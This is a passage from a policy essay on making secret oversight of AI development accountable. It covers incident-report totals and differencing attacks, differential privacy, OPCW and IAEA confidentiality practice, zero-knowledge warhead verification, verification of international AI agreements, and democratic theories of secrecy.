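New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must issue annual reports. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't require the AI Office to publish a yearly total. Each year, EU countries send the European Commission any whistleblowing statistics they have,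 but these combine AI with many other subjects.

A single incident could therefore appear in California's total, be missing from New York's, and be reported to Brussels without being made public. Anyone who adds up the published figures will also count some incidents twice. The three authorities could fix the double counting by giving each incident a shared code number and publishing how many incidents appear in more than one total.

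### Subtracting one total from another

Frequent totals are more useful to a legislature, but they can reveal individual results. Suppose the example authority publishes a running total every month. On 1 June it reports that it has tested 17 models and that two exceeded the threshold. On 3 June a developer tells investors that it has submitted its new model. On 1 July the authority reports 18 models tested and three above the threshold. Anyone can subtract the first report from the second and learn that the new model exceeded the threshold, which is called a differencing attack.

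Bands only sometimes help. If the authority used bands of five, both reports would say 0 to 4 and the result would stay hidden. But when the true total rose from four to five, the published band would change to 5 to 9. If only one model had been tested since the last report, readers would know its result.

Adding a second model to the month gives partial protection. If the total rises by one, the public can't tell which of the two models exceeded the threshold, but each developer can if the authority has told it how its own model did.

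Quarterly totals are safer because each covers about ten models. But if the models arrive in random order, a given quarter has a 15% chance of including none of the six dangerous ones, and there is a 56% chance that at least one quarter in the year includes none. An unchanged total would then show that all ten models scored at or below the threshold. Some developers might welcome that disclosure, but one that sells to the military might not want its rivals to know.

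Corrections can leak information in the same way. If the authority changes last year's total from six to five, and one developer is known to have appealed against its result, readers can guess that the appeal succeeded.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn by subtraction. The publisher adds a random number to each total, and the method comes with a precise definition of how much protection this gives. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take two versions of the authority's records, *A* and *B*, that are identical except for one model's result. A publishing method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible published figures,

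Pr[*M*(*A*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*B*) is in *S*].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so whether a model exceeded the threshold can change the probability of any published figure by a factor of 2.7 at most. A rival that already knows the other 39 results might think there is a 15% chance that the last model is dangerous. The published total could raise that estimate to 32% at most, whereas an exact total would reveal the last result.

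The noise added to a count is usually drawn from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors common and large ones increasingly rare. One model can change the count by at most one, so the chance that the noise is larger than *t* in either direction is e^(−ε*t*). At ε = 1, this chance is 5% when *t* is ln 20, or about 3. If the true count is six, the published figure therefore has a 95% chance of being between about three and nine.

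Adding the same noise to the FBI's 7,413 searches would make little difference, since an error of three is 0.04% of that total, but it is half of the authority's true figure. The noise would also hide trends, because two yearly figures can differ by about four from noise alone. Readers couldn't tell whether a rise from six to nine was real.

Repeated publication weakens the protection. A model tested in January counts toward all 12 monthly running totals, and the epsilons add up. To keep the sum at 1, the authority would have to publish each total at ε = 1/12, which makes the error 12 times as large. A count of six would then be uncertain by about 36 either way, even though only 40 models exist. The authority also couldn't publish the exact total anywhere else, because one exact figure would undo the protection.

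Noise also creates a problem of trust, because an authority that wanted to report three dangerous models instead of six could do so and blame chance. To prevent this, it could log a commitment to a secret random number in January, combine that number with a public random number drawn in December, and use the result to generate the noise. It could then prove in zero knowledge that it had added exactly that noise to the true count. The secret number is necessary because anyone could calculate and subtract noise that came only from public numbers.

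### When a total is worth publishing

A total works best when it is large and no single case can change it much. On a like-for-like count, the FBI's searches fell from 119,383 to 57,094, and the drop would have been just as clear with the figures rounded to the nearest thousand or with a lot of noise added. Officials therefore have little excuse for hiding figures of that size, and readers should put most of their effort into checking what the figures leave out.

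Small totals are less informative than they seem, even when they are exact. If each of 40 models had a 15% chance of exceeding the threshold, the yearly count would average six but would fall between two and ten in about 96% of years. A rise from six to nine might therefore be due to AI becoming more dangerous or only to chance.

The example authority should still publish its exact total once a year, with the number of models it tested and the number it delayed. A yearly figure of six out of 40 doesn't identify anyone, and adding noise or publishing a wide range instead would protect little of value. The developer of both delayed models will learn slightly more than the public, because it can work out that the authority delayed none of its rivals' models. But that developer also has the best reason to ask whether the authority treated it fairly, so this leak probably does more good than harm.

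A total, such as two delays, can't show whether any delay was justified, so the cleared panel would still have to read the files.

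## When the overseer answers to many states

In a single country, the government can vet a panel that reads secret files, and the courts can punish a member who leaks. An inspectorate that polices an AI agreement among rival states has neither advantage. China and the United States, for example, won't accept each other's security clearances. The inspected states also fund the inspectorate and sit on its governing board. Each will suspect that some inspectors work for a rival's intelligence service, and those services will all want to read the inspectorate's files. Only governments represent citizens on the board, and a government may have something to hide.

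Two treaty inspectorates have worked under these conditions for decades.

### Secrets at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 member states have destroyed their chemical weapons and that their factories aren't making new ones. Its inspectors visit commercial plants, so they see trade secrets as well as military ones.

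The OPCW uses shared labels in place of a shared clearance system. Under its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2017), the state that supplies confidential information chooses one of three levels of secrecy for it. Other members should protect it at least as well as comparable secrets of their own. Staff sign secrecy agreements. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives access to confidential information about activities on its territory, which gives it time to object. Where possible, staff store files in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility they describe.

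Inspectors can read the most sensitive papers, such as process diagrams and customer lists, at the plant and leave them there. They may have to change their clothes before or after entering an area, because dust on a sleeve can serve as a chemical sample. They leave behind any equipment that can't be cleaned well enough. In a data centre, inspectors could similarly read training records on the developer's screens and leave behind any laptop they had connected to its network.

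A state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. If inspectors have consulted the state fully and still consider a fact relevant to compliance, the state can't keep that fact out of their preliminary findings. An AI treaty would need the same rule, because a developer could call almost any detail of training a trade secret.

In a review of its work, OPCW (2023) counted 40 confidentiality incidents since the previous review in 2018. Seventeen occurred in 2020, possibly because the pandemic had increased remote communication. Almost all of these happened because member states broke the rules for delivering confidential material. The OPCW also reported advanced cyberattacks aimed specifically at it. By mid-2022, only 123 states had told it how they handled its secrets. An AI inspectorate should therefore send its members as little secret material as it can, since the material will be only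 as secure as the most careless member keeps it.

### A commission for leaks

If a state complains of a leak, the OPCW's director-general investigates and writes two reports, a full one for those directly involved and one without the confidential details, which any member state can request. A state that still isn't satisfied can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission. States nominate the commission's 20 members, four from each of five regions, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a non-binding report, though two states can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision.

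The commission keeps its administration outside the OPCW, the organisation it may have to judge. In the *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (OPCW, 1997), the members argued that using the OPCW's secretariat as their registry would create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, also in The Hague, has served as the registry under an agreement signed in 1998.

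By May 2016, nobody had brought the commission a real dispute, and OPCW (2016) described its members practising for one. Eight years later, Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, told members that their mock case would cover conciliation and arbitration, with help from the Permanent Court for the first time. The lack of cases might mean that serious leaks are rare, or that states prefer to settle them quietly. Either way, nobody knows how well the commission would handle a dispute between two great powers.

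Its rules are also lopsided. They deal mainly with information that got out when it shouldn't have, and only states and the organisation can be parties, so a journalist who thinks the OPCW has kept too much secret can't bring a case.

### One sentence about each country

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency says it applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 activities in the field. Under its standard agreement with a state, it may publish only summaries of what it learns from inspections, and only if its governing board approves and the states concerned agree.

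Each year, though, it publishes a conclusion in carefully graded language:

| States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|
| 75 states with a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 61 other states with both | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Five nuclear-armed states with voluntary agreements | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

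The first two rows are for 2024, and the wording in the last comes from IAEA (2024), which covers 2023. The agency uses "all" rather than "declared" only when it is satisfied that the state's declarations are correct and that the state has no hidden material or activities. An AI inspectorate could use similar grades, for example to separate states whose declared data centres followed the rules from states where it was also satisfied that they had no undeclared ones.

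Governments see more of the agency's reporting than the public does. The blog post *IAEA's Report for 2024 on Safeguards in Iran* (2025) calls the version on the agency's website "the public part" of its yearly report. Governments also receive reports on particular countries before the public does. IAEA (2026), for instance, is marked as derestricted by the board at its meeting on 4 March 2026.

Some of the fuller report reaches the public when governments discuss it. In June 2026, the EU told the board that the agency had drawn the broader conclusion about "all" material for 75 states in 2025, and that its evaluation was still under way for another 63. It also said that the agency can't draw any conclusion about states that keep an outdated agreement for small quantities of material. These statements are useful because readers would learn very little from an inspectorate that could only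 report that it was satisfied. But a citizen of one of the 63 states can't tell whether the evaluation is slow because of paperwork or because inspectors suspect something.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear scientists have worked on a harder version of the problem. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors want to know that the objects are real warheads, but the owner can't let them learn the design.

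One answer is an information barrier, a sealed box that measures the object and shows only a green light for a pass or a red one for a fail. In a project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed and built one that checked an object's gamma rays for signs of weapons-grade plutonium.

The owner worries that the box might secretly store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors worry that it might show green whatever is inside. The inspectors can't take the box home afterwards to check, because by then it has measured a secret object. They could instead ask for ten identical boxes, pick one at random to use and take four of the others apart. If taking a box apart always exposes tampering, an owner who had rigged some of the ten would get a rigged box into use undetected at most 11% of the time.

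A box that checks only for enough weapons-grade plutonium would also pass a lump that had never been in a bomb. Later work has therefore mostly compared each object with a "template", a warhead already known to be genuine.

### The zero-knowledge method

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make this comparison without recording the design. It uses detectors filled with a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors need no electronics, so there is no computer to hack.

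1. The owner secretly puts bubbles into two sets of detectors beforehand. They form a negative image of the warhead, with more bubbles where fewer neutrons will get through.
2. The inspectors decide which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds more bubbles.
4. The inspectors count the bubbles. If the objects match and the owner was honest, every detector has about the same total.

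Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector. The owner preloads that detector with about 700 bubbles, so the total is about 1,000. A dummy that lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles would bring the total to about 1,100. Chance normally moves the total by about 32 either way, so the extra 100 would look suspicious even in one detector, and the test uses many. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares the result for a genuine warhead to adding a photograph to its negative, which leaves an even grey.

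The number of bubbles the owner puts in has to vary between tests as much as it would if neutrons had produced them. If the owner put in exactly 700 each time, the total would vary by only about 17, and inspectors who repeated the test could work out from this that the neutrons had made about 300.

An owner with a dummy could prepare one set of detectors to suit it, but half the time the inspectors would put that set behind the template, and both images would come out wrong. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the owner's chance of passing every round would be below one in a thousand. A failed test reveals something about how the objects differ, but only an owner who cheats or makes a mistake runs that risk.

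The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) later showed the same approach working in a laboratory, using arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes as test objects. Other researchers wanted a test that could also tell isotopes apart, since a dummy made of the wrong kind of uranium might have the right shape and density. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) did this with high-energy light. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) used neutrons and an "encrypting filter" to disguise the measurement. An earlier version of that idea had existed only in simulation, and the new experiment was still simple, with a single-pixel detector and three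 viewing angles. All these experiments used stand-ins for warheads.

Both sides also have to trust the template. If the owner supplies a dummy as the template, 100 identical dummies will pass, which is the input problem in physical form. The 2019 paper proposes that the inspectors and the owner together pick a weapon at random as the template and move it under joint custody. No measurement can replace this step. The evidence that the weapon is real is its placement, since a state is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it may need to fire.

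### Proposals for AI agreements

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply similar ideas to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They divide the job much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would check that declared computing follows the rules and that no large undeclared computing exists. The paper describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle verify compliance if fully built:

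| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they do for confidential analysis | Some versions common, but technical problems unsolved; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips; the strongest versions need new hardware nearby |
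| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing | Technical problems unsolved; sensors still to make and install |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in private | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Simple, but accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others | In use for other treaties, but hard for third parties to check |

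The network tap resembles an information barrier, and both sides would have to trust it for the same reasons. The sensors would work with records that the developer can't change later. The developer could log commitments to the stages of a training run, and inspectors could pick some stages at random to repeat on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides can guard. If 20 of 1,000 stages were false, a random sample of 100 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

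Inspectors would use the sensors to check that the declared stages account for all the computing. Suppose the sensor readings indicate that a data centre did a million chip-days of work, but the developer declares 900,000. The missing 100,000 would be enough to run 1,000 chips in secret for 100 days. Sensors accurate to within 5% could miss 50,000 chip-days even if the declaration seemed to match their readings. The developer might also explain a gap by claiming its chips ran inefficiently, so the inspectors would need a good estimate of how efficiently they could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

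They conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that it will probably be possible to get round the chip, tap and sensor layers until there is substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that low-tech methods will probably be critical if states need verification soon. It also recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can look closely at one without seeing the other. This seems the easiest of its suggestions to act on now, although moving existing data centres would be expensive.

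*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more gradual route. Developers or states would use special hardware, such as a secure processor in a tamper-proof case, to prove individual claims about how much computing a training run used or what kinds of data went into it. This practice could lead to a formal agreement. But the hardware can't show what happens in data centres that don't have it, and the paper acknowledges that governments could continue an AI race there in secret.

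These proposals date from the middle of 2025. The enclave attacks published that autumn are a particular problem for an international agreement, because the machine's owner may be a state with excellent laboratories. The more efficient proofs of 2026 cover a model's answers but not its training, and the organisations in the Gemini pilot weren't military rivals. Negotiators would be wrong to assume that a technical system is ready for use in a treaty.

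Baker and colleagues also warn that verifying a rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one.

### Hosting the log and choosing the people

If the example authority became an international body, its log would need a host that no rival controls. The OPCW commission's use of an outside court as its registry is a reasonable model. Each bloc of states should supply some of the log's witnesses to guard against split views.

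The number of witnesses and the size of the quorum matter more here than in one country, because states in a bloc may cheat or walk out together. With 13 witnesses and a quorum of nine, two conflicting versions of the log could both reach a quorum only if at least five witnesses signed both, so a bloc of four couldn't do it. If the same four refused to sign anything, the other nine could keep the log going. In general, the arrangement can withstand a bloc only if the bloc has fewer than a third of the witnesses. Negotiators would probably argue at length about which bloc a supposedly neutral country belonged to.

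The log's dates would also be more sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to work out that a state's new model is ready. The log should therefore use fixed-size weekly batches from the start.

No panel of cleared intermediaries will please every state. If each state could veto any candidate, the panel might never meet. It would be better to start with 20 candidates from all regions, let each of two rival powers remove five, and draw the panel by lot from the rest. Each power could then exclude the people it trusted least, but neither could choose the panel. Panel members could read the most secret files on the inspected state's premises, as chemical weapons inspectors do, and take away only an agreed finding.

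The complaints process should be open to more people than the OPCW's is. Developers should be able to complain about unequal treatment even when their own government would rather stay quiet, and outsiders should be able to complain about too much secrecy. The World Bank offers a precedent. Since 1993 it has had a panel that hears from people who say its projects have harmed them, though the panel reports to the Bank's board, so governments still decide what happens next.

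### What citizens get from assurance among governments

If two rival governments have both seen the evidence and neither objects to a conclusion, citizens have better evidence for it than either government's word, because each government would gain by exposing the other. This evidence is weaker when both governments benefit from silence. If both were breaking a limit on training, each might prefer not to mention the other's violation, and their citizens would see only a clean yearly report.

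The public can also read the rules. The OPCW has published its 67-page confidentiality policy, whereas the White House has withheld all seven pages of its framework for testing AI models. An outsider can therefore say exactly what the OPCW's inspectors may record and who can overrule them, without seeing any inspection reports.

Seeing results is harder. Under the policy, the director-general can publish unclassified information about a particular state only if that state has asked for or agreed to its release. Requests for anything more go to the governing bodies, where the states sit. Civil society groups can attend some of the meetings, but attending or speaking doesn't give them access to the files. At the November 2025 conference, where states noted the yearly report on how the organisation handles secrets, 132 non-governmental organisations took part and eleven gave presentations, including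 one concerned with existential risks from AI, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

An AI treaty could reverse the rule on consent, so that the inspectorate would publish its findings on each state unless that state objected within 60 days. The findings would name the state and give a graded conclusion, the number of inspections the inspectorate requested, and the number the state refused. If a state objected, the inspectorate would publish the objection, so citizens would know that their government had chosen to keep the details secret.

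## Whether these tools make the body answerable to the public

Bovens calls a body accountable when it has to explain itself to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Each tool helps with part of this. For example, if an inspectorate publishes a government's objection to its findings, citizens know that their government is hiding something, but they still can't make it explain why.

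An explanation needs reasons, and those have to come from people. The legislature could require the example authority to write down its reasons for each decision and log a commitment to them before the decision takes effect, so that it couldn't invent better ones later. Deeks (2020) argues that giving reasons in secret has benefits even if no outsider reviews them. Officials write for the colleagues who carry out the decision, for later administrations, for allies, and for a public that may one day read the file.

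| Tool | What it helps with | What it shows | Whom the public must now trust | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Explanation | That no logged record has changed or disappeared | The witnesses, and whoever can open the entries | Two conflicting versions of the log; a receipt with no matching entry |
| Cleared intermediary | Questions and judgement | Whether decisions were reasonable on the evidence | Its members and whoever appoints them | Late reports, empty seats, many refused requests |
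| Audit of the overseer | Questions and judgement | How often staff broke rules, got a different result on a retest or missed a planted fault | The auditor and whoever can dismiss it | Staff who know the sample in advance; scandals soon after clean reports |
| Trusted research environment | Questions | Patterns across many cases | The committee that approves projects and the people who check results | Long waits; a register with no critical studies |
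| Secure multi-party computation and enclaves | Questions agreed in advance | The result of a calculation on hidden data | Participants not to lie or collude; for enclaves, the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | An attestation that doesn't match the published code; a new attack on the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Judgement of narrow claims | That a statement is true of the logged records | Whoever made the records and wrote the conditions | A missing proof; checking programs that disagree |
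| Published totals | Prompting questions | How common something is | Whoever defines and counts the cases | An unexplained change of definition; a total that doesn't match the log |

The second column doesn't list consequences because no tool imposes them by itself. A panel that finds favouritism can report it, but consequences follow only if someone who reads the report has power over the authority.

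### Openness about secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson makes the classic democratic defence of secrecy in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He points out that some policies stop working if officials make them public, including some that citizens would probably approve of. One of his tests is whether there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that officials may keep the details secret if the public can openly debate whether they should. For example, a city can debate whether its police should use undercover officers without naming the officers. By this standard, the example authority could keep its danger threshold secret if the legislature had publicly debated why it should be secret, for how long, and who could see it.

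People can't debate a secret that they don't know exists. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) develops a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists but not what it is, while they don't even know that a deep secret exists.

Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a scale. Suppose the authority's director secretly keeps a second, higher threshold for models that the military wants. The depth of that secret depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. If only three officials in the director's office know, it is very deep. It becomes shallower if the authority's lawyers know, because their job is to object to illegal rules, and shallower still if the public knows that some exemption exists.

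Pozen argues that freedom of information requests and lawsuits work badly against deep secrets because people have to know roughly what they are looking for. Protect Democracy could ask for the White House framework because a published order had mentioned it. Pozen would rather make officials announce the types of action they have taken, and the legal authority for them, without giving details. He also mentions Sweden's more ambitious system, in which agencies list their documents in an official register.

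### Turning deep secrets into shallow ones

A labelled log is a register of this kind, and nobody can remove an entry from it unnoticed. If the director logged the second threshold, anyone could see two entries labelled "threshold".

Unlabelled batches would make the second threshold a deep secret again for everyone except the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof that the log contains only one threshold would fix this, but somebody would first have to think to ask for it. Secure computation and information requests have the same weakness, because people can use them only to answer questions they already know to ask.

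Published totals do better, because people can learn from a report of two delays that the authority delays models at all. Transluce's promised list of refused requests and a public register of rejected research projects would work the same way. People with unrestricted access to the files can also find things nobody suspected. The FBI did not count its uses of a filter for finding Americans' messages, and the public learned of the filter only after Justice Department lawyers had.

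Confirming that a secret exists can give it away. If someone asked whether the authority had tested an unannounced military model, the authority might have to refuse to confirm or deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as defensible if the public can debate the permitted grounds for them and someone checks that officials don't use other grounds.

None of this would expose a second threshold that the director kept privately and never logged. The log's labels also have to be specific because, as Pozen notes, hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough. The authority could always say that everyone knew it tested models. Shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, and Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to those that do.

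### Consenting to decisions nobody can see

The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska has argued that citizens can authorise decisions whose details they don't know. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) starts from the common view that a law binds people because the right body made it in the right way, even if they think the law is mistaken. If their opinion of the content doesn't affect the law's authority, they don't need to know every detail. But they do need to know the rules officials must follow when deciding, and someone has to check that officials follow them.

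Her argument covers only shallow secrets, because nobody can respect a restriction they have never heard of. It would allow the example authority to keep its test results secret, but it gives much less support to the White House, which withheld the rules as well.

*Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) argues that necessity can't make secrecy legitimate, because no rule can define in advance what counts as necessary. Whatever limit the law sets, officials can say that a new emergency requires them to exceed it. Mokrosinska's later essay on the Blog of the APA, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), describes how British ministers vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. They were supposed to use the veto only in exceptional cases, but the Information Commissioner warned that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional.

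She thinks that, at best, people may later be glad that officials acted as they did. They can do that only if they eventually see the files, which is a strong reason to set a date for opening each of the authority's commitments.

### Reassuring audits and misleading numbers

A body can satisfy Thompson's test and still be bad at its job, and the usual remedy is an audit. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, by the accounting professor Michael Power, described how auditing had spread in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power worried that auditors were checking organisations' systems of control more than the work itself, which reassured everyone without telling them much.

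The White House accord could easily go this way, since nothing in its four layers requires the outside auditor to do more than read the internal team's paperwork.

Maltby rejects Power's diagnosis in the title of *There is no such thing as audit society*, and Power (2022) looks back on the idea self-critically in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*. American inspectors also find serious deficiencies in many of the company audits they examine, which one wouldn't expect of an empty ritual. Whether a check is more than a ritual seems to depend on what the auditor examines. Planted models and repeat tests examine the authority's work, so they could expose failures even if its paperwork were perfect.

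The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to a related belief, that publishing more information makes people more trustworthy. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from her BBC lectures, she argues that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. People who know that everything they write will become public may write blander and less honest reports. She also thinks that targets and league tables mostly make professionals answerable to regulators and funders, although governments say these measures serve the public.

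Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who can't invent reasons for the public may start to act only on reasons that outsiders understand, which he thinks is worse than inventing them. His example is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely on how little they spent on overhead. This pushed charities to cut spending on staff and systems they needed.

The panel's report on unequal testing hours could have a similar effect. Suppose the authority responds by giving every model exactly 40 hours. A tester who sees after 12 hours that an attack is hopeless could no longer spend the other 28 on a more worrying model. The testing would be worse, even though the published figures would look fair.

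O'Neill would instead have independent people with enough time and experience examine the work and report on it. The cleared panel does roughly this, and secrecy helps because testers can give the panel their real reasons in private. So instead of setting a target for testing hours, the authority should publish the panel's view of whether testers used their time well. It should still prove that it used the same threshold for every model, because testers don't need discretion over that. Nguyen himself accepts that transparency is worthwhile despite its drawbacks when the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

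### Overseers whom nobody can watch

Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, raises a different objection to relying on a panel that works in private. He doubts that a court or group of experts, asked to decide which secrets the American president must share with Congress, would know enough about the wider politics to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. They would also weigh the risks of disclosure according to their own values. Because their decisions would matter politically, parties would try to fill the body with allies, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. He points to the surveillance court, whose approval of the NSA's programmes aroused suspicion after Snowden's leaks.

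Sagar expects little of reviewers inside the government either, since they may have no more reason to favour openness than the officials they review. In response, Aftergood's (2014) review of *Secrets and Leaks* cites an appeals panel within the executive branch that reviews agencies' decisions to classify documents. From 1996 to 2012, the panel completely overturned 27% of the decisions it reviewed and partly overturned another 41%.

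The figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders always protect each other. The panel's members come from several agencies, which may help explain the figures. But they don't mean that two-thirds of government secrets are unnecessary, because people probably appeal the decisions that look weakest.

Sagar concludes that the public has to rely partly on leaks, which he calls "bitter medicine". He would excuse a leak that reveals an abuse of power, rests on clear evidence, doesn't disproportionately endanger the public, and discloses as little as possible. He thinks leakers should also give their names, unless they are exposing gross wrongdoing. He regrets that the public can never be sure which leaks to believe.

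With a log, anyone could check a leaked document against the authority's logged commitment, provided the leaker also released the document's salt. A forgery would fail the check, and the authority couldn't dismiss a genuine document as a fake. But this would also make dangerous leaks more credible, and a genuine document can still mislead people if the leaker holds back the rest of the file.

### Knowing without being able to act

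Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see a system can understand and govern it. One of the ten limits of transparency they list is that information may change nothing if the people who receive it have no power. Senator Budd and Representative Khanna were in roughly that position when they wrote their letters about the American testing centre. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience. Likewise, an authority that publishes a flawless proof every December is not accountable if no one checks the proof.

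Jonathan Bruno's dissertation, *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, agrees that disclosure is rarely enough and proposes adversarial practices to challenge unjustified secrecy. For the example authority, this could mean paying an opposition party's research office to run the checking software.

The legislature can also set consequences for failures before anyone knows whom they will hurt. The rules about unlogged approvals and empty panel seats would do this, and another rule could require a public hearing if an audit finds a certain number of errors. Because these consequences are automatic, they don't depend on a politician being brave enough to act, though a later legislature could repeal them.

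Even with such rules, the authority would answer mainly to the panel, the auditor and the legislature. The public could check some of their work and vote for different legislators, but it couldn't question the authority itself. Most citizens have a similarly indirect relationship with a tax office or an army, so this weakness isn't unique to these tools. Public accountability would therefore depend heavily on the quality of the panel members, the auditor and the legislators.

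### Effects on trust and conduct

Some evidence suggests that hearing about oversight reassures people. In a 2013 experiment, the Pew Research Center varied how it described a government surveillance programme to Americans. Support was 12 points higher among the roughly 1,000 people who were told that the programme had court approval than among the roughly 1,000 who were told nothing about courts. With groups of this size, chance rarely produces a gap of more than about four points.

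However, Pew did not tell its respondents how well the courts did their job. So mentioning oversight can raise support even if the oversight is poor, which gives governments a reason to set up weak overseers.

Researchers at the University of Texas have polled Americans repeatedly to study whether intelligence agencies gain trust by being more open. The first poll, a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people described by Lawfare, was meant as a baseline. *Glasnost for US Intelligence*, by Busby and Slick, reported that Americans generally thought the agencies were effective but few understood who supervised them. The agencies then became less open, but *2019 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, by Slick and Busby, found no apparent effect on public support.

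Party loyalty seemed to matter more. Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence in 2020* found that 27% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans thought Congress was responsible for keeping the agencies within the law. A later round, published by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found that people's opinions of the agencies increasingly depended on whether they themselves supported the president. Much else changed between the polls, so they can't isolate the effect of openness. But they give an oversight body little reason to expect a good annual report to win over many people.

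The evidence that inspection changes conduct is better, though it comes from a very different setting. The economist Benjamin Olken ran a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. This supports having an auditor read all the authority's files rather than relying on interested citizens to catch mistakes.

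The example authority would make too few decisions for a similar experiment on its own staff. If auditors closely watched 20 of its 40 decisions and this halved an error rate of 10%, there would be one flawed decision among those 20 instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

### Making the tools check one another

The tools are more convincing together if they provide counts of the same things from different sources. At the end of the year, the authority's labelled log contains 40 submissions, 40 results and 40 decisions. In its published totals, the authority reports testing 40 models, finding six above the threshold and delaying two. The panel reports how many files it read and what it found in them, and all these figures have to agree.

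Suppose the authority tested a 41st model, which was also dangerous, and wants to hide it. It has three options:

- It could log the model but leave it out of the total. Anyone could then see 41 submissions in the log and 40 in the report. If the log used unlabelled batches, only the auditor would notice.
- It could include the model in the total but count it as safe, reporting six dangerous models out of 41. The public couldn't see the mistake because the scores are secret, but the panel could. The authority also couldn't produce a valid proof that only six of the logged scores exceeded the threshold. It would need the panel's silence and an excuse for the missing proof.
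- It could keep the model out of the log, the total and the files it gives the panel. All three would then agree on 40.

The last option works if the developer cooperates, so the authority and one developer can defeat all three checks without corrupting any witness or panel member. Catching them would take evidence that neither controls, such as a list of models on the market, a cloud company's records or testimony from an employee willing to talk.

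O'Neill says that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds nothing to its credibility. Similarly, if the panel takes its count from the authority's own spreadsheet, a match with the published total is very weak evidence that the total is correct. The panel should ask each of the eight developers for a signed list of the models they submitted. A developer involved in the deception could still lie, but it would have to lie in writing, and the legislature could make that a crime.

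### Spreading trust or moving it

Many proposed arrangements for AI oversight move trust from one party to another. For example, a company that invites an outside evaluator asks the public to trust the evaluator instead. This can help if the evaluator is more trustworthy, but the public still depends on one organisation.

Spreading trust means making a cover-up require several parties who would normally expose each other. Suppose each overseer has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to hide something. If hiding it takes three independent overseers, the chance falls to one in a thousand. If the same president appoints all three and can dismiss them, the chance may be close to one in ten again, even though the public now has three reassuring reports instead of one.

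Mokrosinska describes two ways to make overseers watch each other. In Germany, the majority and opposition parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser has proposed giving information first to a small group, which can vote to pass it on to a larger one. The small group then has to consider that others may later read the same information and ask why the group did nothing.

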